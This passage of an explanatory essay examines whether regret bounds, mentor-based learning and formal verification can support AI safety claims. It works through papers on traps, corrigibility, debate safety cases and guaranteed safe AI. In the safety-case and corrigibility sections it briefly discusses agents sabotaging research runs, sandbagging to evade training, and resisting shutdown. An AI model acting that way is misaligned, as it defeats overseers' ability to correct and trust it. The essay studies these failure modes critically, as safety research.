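In the problems so far, the learner had to avoid failed trials, but no experiment changed the functions f and g. In other problems, one action permanently changes what the learner can achieve. Suppose a learner could earn 0.9 per round, but its first action limits every future reward to 0.1, which it then earns in each of the next 1,000 rounds. It has zero regret against a comparator that restarts from the learner's current state, like the agent stuck in Hell in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, but it earns 800 less over those rounds than a policy that avoided the mistake.

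Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, found the same weakness in the standard definition of regret. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on all actions so far, and let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's actions. Standard regret against a fixed action y adds up

f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y).

In each round, the comparator replaces the learner's latest action but keeps all its earlier ones. Arora and colleagues note that this describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner secretly takes another. This comparison also lets an algorithm reduce its regret by making the comparator do badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of standard regret when the environment adapts to the learner.

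Policy regret replaces the second term with f_t(y, …, y), the loss if the comparator had chosen y from the beginning. In the example, this gives a regret of about 800 instead of zero.

Policy regret is a better definition, but no learner can always keep it low. To prove this, Arora and colleagues construct an environment in which the first action determines every later loss. Those losses are all 1 if the first action was a particular action y, and all 0 otherwise. A learner that starts with y with probability p has an expected policy regret of about pT over T rounds, while its standard regret is zero. With two actions, y can always be set to the one that the learner is more likely to choose first, so p is at least one half.

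Low policy regret becomes possible if the environment forgets. Suppose losses depend only on the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues group rounds into batches of length τ > m, and repeat one action throughout each batch. The effects of earlier choices then disappear partway through the batch. If the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

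τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For example, let R(J) = √J, T = 1,000,000, m = 5 and τ = 100. The bound is 10,000 + 50,000 + 100 = 60,100, or about 0.06 per round. This covers temporary losses, such as those from switching between actions. It doesn't cover a permanent trap, because the trap's effects outlast any batch.

### Asymptotic optimality and traps

One might hope for less than low regret and ask only that the learner eventually does as well as possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this goal is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

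V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

Here h_t is everything that has happened to the agent before time t, V^π is the expected future reward of its policy, and V\* is the highest expected future reward possible. Both values are calculated from the agent's own history, so this comparator also restarts after any damage.

The main theorem assumes that in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or reach a point after which that event is inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power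 before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some dangerous sequence of actions ten times and then stops. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt isn't optimal in that environment, and the definition requires it to be optimal in all of them. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent keeps trying as long as the opportunity comes up. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

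A similar theorem shows that, for agents that are optimal only on average over time, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Neither theorem bounds how long this takes, so it could take much longer than anyone plans to run the agent.

The results also don't apply to every agent that learns. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In a simplified example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another action has given none so far but might one day start giving a reward of 1 forever. After a failed attempt at step 100, one more attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a great reward, but it avoids testing everything. Cohen and colleagues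 consider this behaviour reasonable, and argue that research on safe exploration needs a goal other than asymptotic optimality.

### A fixed baseline

The most modest alternative is to compare the learner with what people already do. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), a learner repeatedly chooses between a default action and several alternatives, such as a company's current website and new designs. At every round t, its total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned. The learner tracks its budget,

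Z_t = (its total reward) − (1 − α) × (the default's total reward),

and must keep it from falling below zero. Within this constraint, the aim is still to minimise regret against the best action.

Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.1. Each round with the default adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget. An alternative might earn nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner has to play the default nine times before trying one. Over 1,000 rounds, it may lose up to 50 compared with the default, enough for 100 trials that earn nothing. If the alternatives turn out to be good, their rewards increase the budget and the learner can explore faster.

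*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to settings where the available actions change from round to round, with a company's existing strategy as the baseline. It also covers the case where the baseline's reward is unknown and the learner must estimate it. In both methods, people need to provide only the baseline and the permitted loss, and the learner does not ask them for help during learning.

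The budget constrains only total reward. If the default website misleads its customers, the learner may satisfy the constraint by misleading them just as much. The constraint can even push the learner toward misleading designs, because an honest design that earned 20% less would use up the budget. Someone has to check the baseline's safety separately before treating it as a safe comparator.

The method also assumes that a bad trial loses at most one round's reward. Suppose the learner plays the default for 1,000 rounds and earns 500, then takes an action that reduces all future rewards to zero. Its total stays at 500, while the required total rises by 0.45 per round. The learner's total first falls below the requirement in round 1,112, more than 100 rounds after the action that made this inevitable. This kind of constraint is useful for testing website designs, but it can't make a surgical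 robot's trials safe.

### A mentor who can be asked

A mentor can warn the learner about dangers it must not discover for itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. At each step, the agent estimates how much it would learn by watching the mentor act. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

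Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably tends to zero, and its expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, and Mentee can do better. The proof assumes that rewards far enough in the future hardly matter, and that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers. It doesn't limit how many times Mentee defers in total. If the probability of deferring fell like 1/√t, for instance, Mentee would still defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

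In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

However, the theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's own history. If Mentee falls into a trap while acting on its own, a mentor who started inside the trap would do no better, and the theorem would still hold. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that faulty generalisation could still destroy the agent. Plaut and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about related research, including Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper on pessimistic agents, which plan for the worst possibility they consider plausible. Plaut and colleagues say that most of this research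 addresses only safety, and that any reward guarantees in it define regret relative to the agent's earlier errors.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures catastrophe directly. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the objective is the product of all payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 0.1% risk per round, the average shortfall per round is only 0.001. Over 1,000 rounds, though, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37%, so its regret is 0.63. A useful theorem therefore has to show that total regret goes to zero as the period gets longer, whereas ordinary theorems only need to show this for average regret.

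The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only by asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2024) assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as the action the mentor would take in the current one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, using the action from the similar situation lowers the payoff by at most Ld, where L is a constant that the agent does not need to know.

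If the number of questions an agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent is provably nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this only if it keeps asking at a steady rate or has more information about the mentor.

The positive theorem adds such information. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn in a standard setting that has no catastrophes. If no single situation is much more likely than the others, a weaker form of simplicity is enough. Total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help then both tend to zero. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks for help when its situation is unlike any in which the mentor has advised it.

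Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then follow separate paths, and the mentor's path doesn't restart after the agent makes a mistake. If a mistake that the mentor would have avoided lowers the agent's reward from 0.9 to 0.1 at every later step, each of those steps adds 0.8 to the agent's regret. Under similar assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

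The bound on average regret can shrink very slowly. After T steps, the bound on total regret grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps for n = 1 and about 10²² for n = 10. The theorem shows that safe learning in such a world is possible in principle, but it does not give a useful bound for a system that sees images or text.

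All these guarantees allow an imperfect mentor, so an agent can match an unsafe mentor and still have zero regret. If the mentor has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per round, an agent that matches it has a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. Human supervisors may also act safely in familiar situations but not in the unfamiliar ones where the agent most needs help. Cohen and colleagues therefore say the choice of mentor should depend on the failure people fear most, with a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

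Cohen and colleagues also consider letting a mentor veto dangerous actions. They think this works better when the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But they suspect that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and wouldn't recognise the danger if an agent proposed them.

A mentor can be safe without being good at the task. Kosoy's 2019 work, as Plaut and colleagues (2025) describe it, assumes a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. In a world with finitely many states, the agent can then approach the optimal reward even if the mentor usually acts poorly. The agent takes an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there, and it chooses the best of the actions it has seen. A less skilled mentor slows the agent's learning, but if the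 mentor takes even one unsafe action, the agent can then choose that action too.

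## The argument from a theorem to a claim of safety

Suppose a theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trained policy's value is within ε of a comparator's. To conclude that the policy will rarely cause severe harm, a developer needs six further premises:

1. The theorem's assumptions hold for the real system.
2. The model people use is the one the analysed algorithm outputs.
3. The bound is informative at the actual sample size, with its constants included.
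4. The objective tracks what matters.
5. The comparator is itself safe.
6. Closeness in average value limits rare, severe harm.

The failure probability δ does not include the chance that one of these six premises is false. If a developer were 95% sure of each premise, and the doubts were independent, they would be only about 74% sure that all six hold. If a premise fails, the system may still be safe, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe that it is.

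### Whether the theorem applies

No real system satisfies a theorem's assumptions exactly. This matters little if the bound weakens gradually as the assumptions fail. Developers can also test some of the assumptions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, if people prefer response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 88% of the time. A clearly different rate for A over C would refute the model for those three responses, but a match would not confirm it for others.

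It is harder to test whether conditions will stay the same, because releasing a system can change them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. The paper infers that the vehicle's failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but adds that people might later drive more aggressively around such vehicles. Even if other drivers behave the same, the inference is weak, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would pass the test 37% of the time. Monitoring after release can show whether the system still faces the conditions that the theorem assumes.

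The second premise can fail because many theorems describe an exact optimum or a randomly chosen past policy, not the model that developers release. The difference is harmless if the released model does almost as well on the theorem's objective, and for KL-penalised training a developer can sometimes check whether it does. The highest possible penalised value on a prompt is again β ln Z, now with the learned reward, and the developer can estimate Z by averaging over samples from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, 10,000 samples estimate this value with a standard error of at most about 0.009. At β = 0.05, the same accuracy can take billions of samples, because a very rare response can dominate the average. HC-RLHF avoids the problem by testing the finished policy.

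The third premise often fails for language models, as the χPO bound illustrated. Theorists can fairly answer that worst-case constants overstate the error and that the methods do much better in practice. But then the evidence for safety is the measured performance, and the theorem only helps explain it. To use the theorem as evidence, a developer has to substitute the actual numbers and show that the resulting bound rules something out.

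### The objective satisfaction assumption

People are most likely to accept that the objective tracks what matters when it predicts human judgements well on new examples. But training can make the policy's responses unlike those examples, so independent human scores of the finished policy's responses are better evidence.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, question a related belief, the "objective satisfaction assumption" that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. In their formal version, the model must achieve the lowest expected loss of any function, including functions its network cannot express. They divide any expected loss above this minimum into approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error, which comes from imperfect training. None of the three can be negative, so the assumption is false if any is positive.

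This definition is very strict. If perfect classification is possible, a classifier that mislabels one image in a million violates the assumption, although its regret is only 0.000001. Regret theorems don't need the assumption, because they bound the shortfall instead of requiring it to be zero. A bigger problem for safety claims, which the paper also points out, is that even a tiny shortfall on the formal objective places no limit on the shortfall on the developer's real goal.

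Maier and colleagues then argue that strong optimisation can make the formal objective and the real goal move in opposite directions. They cite results in which the outcome depends on whether the objective's errors have a heavier tail than the real goal. Because nobody can measure these tails, they call the harmful case "a plausible default" and propose a limit on optimisation. But not knowing the tails doesn't make the harmful case likely, and the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Nor can we use the theory to decide where to set the limit without knowing the tails.

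Maier and colleagues' final step, from a diverging objective to loss of human control, depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. They acknowledge that David Thorstad and others dispute that this is inevitable.

### Whether the comparator is safe

This premise is easiest to support when the comparator is a system already in use, because raters can score its responses. Many comparators exist only as formulas. For example, nobody can sample from the regularized optimum under the true reward, because its formula contains that reward, which is unknown.

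If a comparator exists only as a formula, a developer can instead try to prove a limit on its harm. Such a proof needs assumptions about the reference policy and the reward, and the regret theorem may not include them.

### From average value to rare harm

In one case, when the comparator gives the best possible response to every prompt, low regret does limit how often responses are very bad. The learner can never beat this comparator, so the regret is an average of losses that are never negative. If the regret is ε, at most a fraction ε/L of responses can lose L or more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a regret of 0.001, at most one response in a thousand can lose the full reward of 1, which still allows up to a million such responses in a billion queries.

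If the comparator is imperfect, its own bad responses add to this million, and the guarantee may no longer limit how many more the learner gives. Suppose the comparator earns a reward of 0.80 on every prompt. A learner that earns 0.81 on 99% of prompts and gives a harmful response worth 0 on the rest averages 0.8019. Its regret is negative, yet it gives ten million harmful responses in a billion queries. When one reward covers both helpfulness and harm, small gains in helpfulness on most prompts can offset many harmful responses.

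Giving severe harm a much lower reward increases its effect on regret, but it also weakens most bounds, because they grow with the range of the reward. If a harmful response scores −1,000 instead of 0, the learner in the example loses about 10 on average, and its regret becomes large. But if the range grows a thousandfold, keeping a bound that shrinks like 1/√n the same size takes about a million times as much data. For comparison data, the amount needed can grow exponentially with the range.

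Another remedy is to make the rate of severe harm the objective. A theorem that limited the increase in this rate to one in a million would allow at most a thousand additional cases in a billion queries. To confirm a rate that low by testing alone, raters would have to find no severe harm in about three million responses.

### Regret bounds inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for the UK AI Security Institute. They say it is the first detailed sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. The system is an AI agent that does research inside a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a report. Developers then reset the data centre.

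Developers train the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue about an answer, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The safety case then makes four claims:

- training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy;
- in such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′;
- continued training keeps the error rate low during use;
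- the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The last two claims involve regret. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can lose, k the number of decisions before retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most of order ρk√T. An error rate of ε′ adds a term of ρε′T to this bound. With ρ = 1, k = 100, ε′ = 0.001 and T = 100 million, the two terms come to 0.01 and 0.001 per decision, ignoring constants. As T grows, the first shrinks but the second stays at 0.001, so the total loss it allows grows in proportion to T. The aligned system is safe by definition, but the argument works only if ρ is small enough that these losses are tolerable in the setting where the system is used.

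The argument also depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotaging the research takes 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in ten million contains at least 10. An agent that made 10 errors in every tenth run and none in the others would have the same error rate but could sabotage 10% of runs. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, and the resets are meant to prevent coordination between runs. To rule out clustering within a run, they would also need a limit on the number of errors in each run.

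Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques" and do not present the regret bound as proof of safety. They don't yet know how to show that a model isn't avoiding high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. The argument also needs evidence that small errors in the debate would not change its outcome, which they do not supply. For the most dangerous systems, they think even a few errors would probably be too many.

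### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees that don't use a comparator. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The bound applies directly to rare harm, so extra helpfulness cannot offset a violation. The argument requires an adequate specification and an accurate world model instead of a safe comparator.

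The paper states this dependence in its definition, where the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model". It warns that a specification may need to be highly accurate, because a capable system can exploit the difference between harm and a measurable stand-in for it. It also suggests a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 0.7% for 5,000.

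In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites a failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions, with software responsible for about 20% of that risk, so eliminating every software failure would reduce the rate only to about 40%.

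Dickson also says that most advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex physical systems. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not rely on this, and the paper supports this reply, since it accepts upper bounds on the probability of harm. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A commenter on the essay similarly points out that one of the paper's examples is much narrower, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

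Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a stronger objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof based on a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort directly on identifying threats. He also says that even small neural networks are far too large for current verification tools, but this second objection does not apply to versions of the proposal that check each output instead of verifying the network.

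*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which fails at 60 will survive. A runtime monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system when they disagree. In the comments on the reply, a critic denies that such models can be both correct and informative for complex systems, and says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

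The critic is right that a correct world model can be too loose to prove anything useful. Monitoring still has a purpose because it tests the world model on which the guarantee depends. How well this works depends on whether a deviation appears early enough for the backup to prevent harm.

Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop this approach. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has cancelled the part meant to produce a general-purpose workflow. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that the programme would instead build tools for mathematical assurance in a wider range of areas, including software and hardware. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and now concentrates on these tools and on cybersecurity. The decision moves the work towards systems that are easier to specify, but it doesn't refute the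 original proposal.

### Guarantees of corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that better task performance can never make up for a breach of the safety requirements.

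Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits for human approval and tells the truth. The result tolerates small errors. If task scores are at most 1 in absolute value, the paper's conditions allow weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. With an error of 0.001 in the combined score and a planning shortfall of 0.001, the probability of failure is at most about 1.2%. This bound is informative if the errors really are that small.

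The abstract, however, requires only that the agent learn each score to a small mean-squared error, while the theorems make the stronger assumption that the error is limited on every possible history of events. As with learned rewards, the average error can be small even when the error on a rare history is large, so average accuracy on test data cannot establish the theorems' assumption.

The theorem for several rounds also depends on a condition that is much stronger than it looks. Let γ be the discount factor, the amount by which the agent multiplies a reward for each round of delay. Let W be the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. Each of three safety margins must exceed

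m = 2Wγ/(1 − γ).

The margins come from the same weights, which restricts γ. The margin for irreversible effects is at most the fourth weight, so the fourth weight must exceed m. The second and third weights are larger, so they must exceed m too. The margin for deference then requires the first weight to exceed 2m. W is therefore greater than 5m, and the formula gives γ < 1/11. The theorem covers only agents that value all future rounds together less than a tenth as much as the current one.

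The theorem's bound on failure also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1) for T rounds, which is about 540 billion for ten rounds at γ = 0.05. Another part of the theorem concerns net benefit to people. Nayebi says this part is informative when the agent's lowest expected task score in any safe history is at least the maximum possible score. An expected score cannot exceed the maximum, so the two must be equal, and the formula then allows no error.

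Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". That is fair for the one-round result, but the theorem for several rounds would need a better bound as well as better data.

Corrigibility is also not the same as safety. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and the guarantee of net benefit assumes that people always switch the agent off when they should. Formal definitions of corrigibility can also be incomplete. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs an agent that provably meets every formal requirement considered in the paper, but gives a case where the agent is still less corrigible than people would want.

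### What a guarantee can establish

Theory has made other technologies safer even though it depends on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Builders still had to inspect materials and test foundations, but they knew from theory what to check.

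A guarantee can be most useful when it rules out a specific failure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs rule out particular faults in the code, which are much easier to specify precisely than harm in general. They don't show that the libraries are harmless in every use or that Claude itself is safe.

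A relative guarantee can also extend evidence about a trusted baseline to a new policy. Suppose raters find no severe harm in 3,000 of the baseline's responses, which puts its rate of severe harm below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If a theorem shows with 95% probability that the new policy's rate is at most 0.05 percentage points higher, the new rate is below 0.15% with at least 90% confidence. This requires that the theorem's objective be the rate of severe harm and that both policies face the same kinds of prompts.

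A failed prediction can also help the developer find a false assumption. If a policy measurably does worse than its theorem allows, either an assumption is false or the result falls within the small failure probability that the theorem permits. The developer can use the proof to list the assumptions to check. For instance, if a policy trained on comparisons falls far short of a well-covered comparator, the developer can check whether the comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model or whether the network is too small to represent the target policy.

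### Questions to ask about a theorem

These questions apply to any theorem offered as evidence of safety. One example is *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), whose abstract treats alignment as a problem in which N people and AI systems exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. The abstract reports a lower bound on the communication this takes and algorithms that achieve agreement. The answers below concern the algorithms, with details from the body of the paper.

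| Question | Answer for Nayebi's algorithms |
|---|---|
| What is the comparator, and how safe is it? | There is none. Each participant's estimate is compared with the others'. |
| What does the theorem bound? | The difference between participants' expected scores. They can agree and all be wrong. |
| Which assumptions matter most? | Participants report their estimates honestly and update their beliefs rationally. |
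| How large is the bound in practice? | With 5 objectives, 2 participants and tolerances of 0.1, about 160 million messages plus 20 for every possible situation, before constants. |
| Does anyone deploy the analysed system? | No. Nayebi presents the algorithms as proof that agreement is possible, not as methods to use. |
| How much severe harm does the bound allow? | It sets no limit. The abstract warns that finite samples under-cover rare situations with high losses. |

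The idealised assumptions have the opposite effect on the lower limit. If even perfectly rational participants can need a lot of communication to agree, less capable ones should not expect to do better in general. But the lower limit is a worst-case result. It shows that some objectives and starting beliefs require a lot of communication, and the objectives in a particular application may not be among them.
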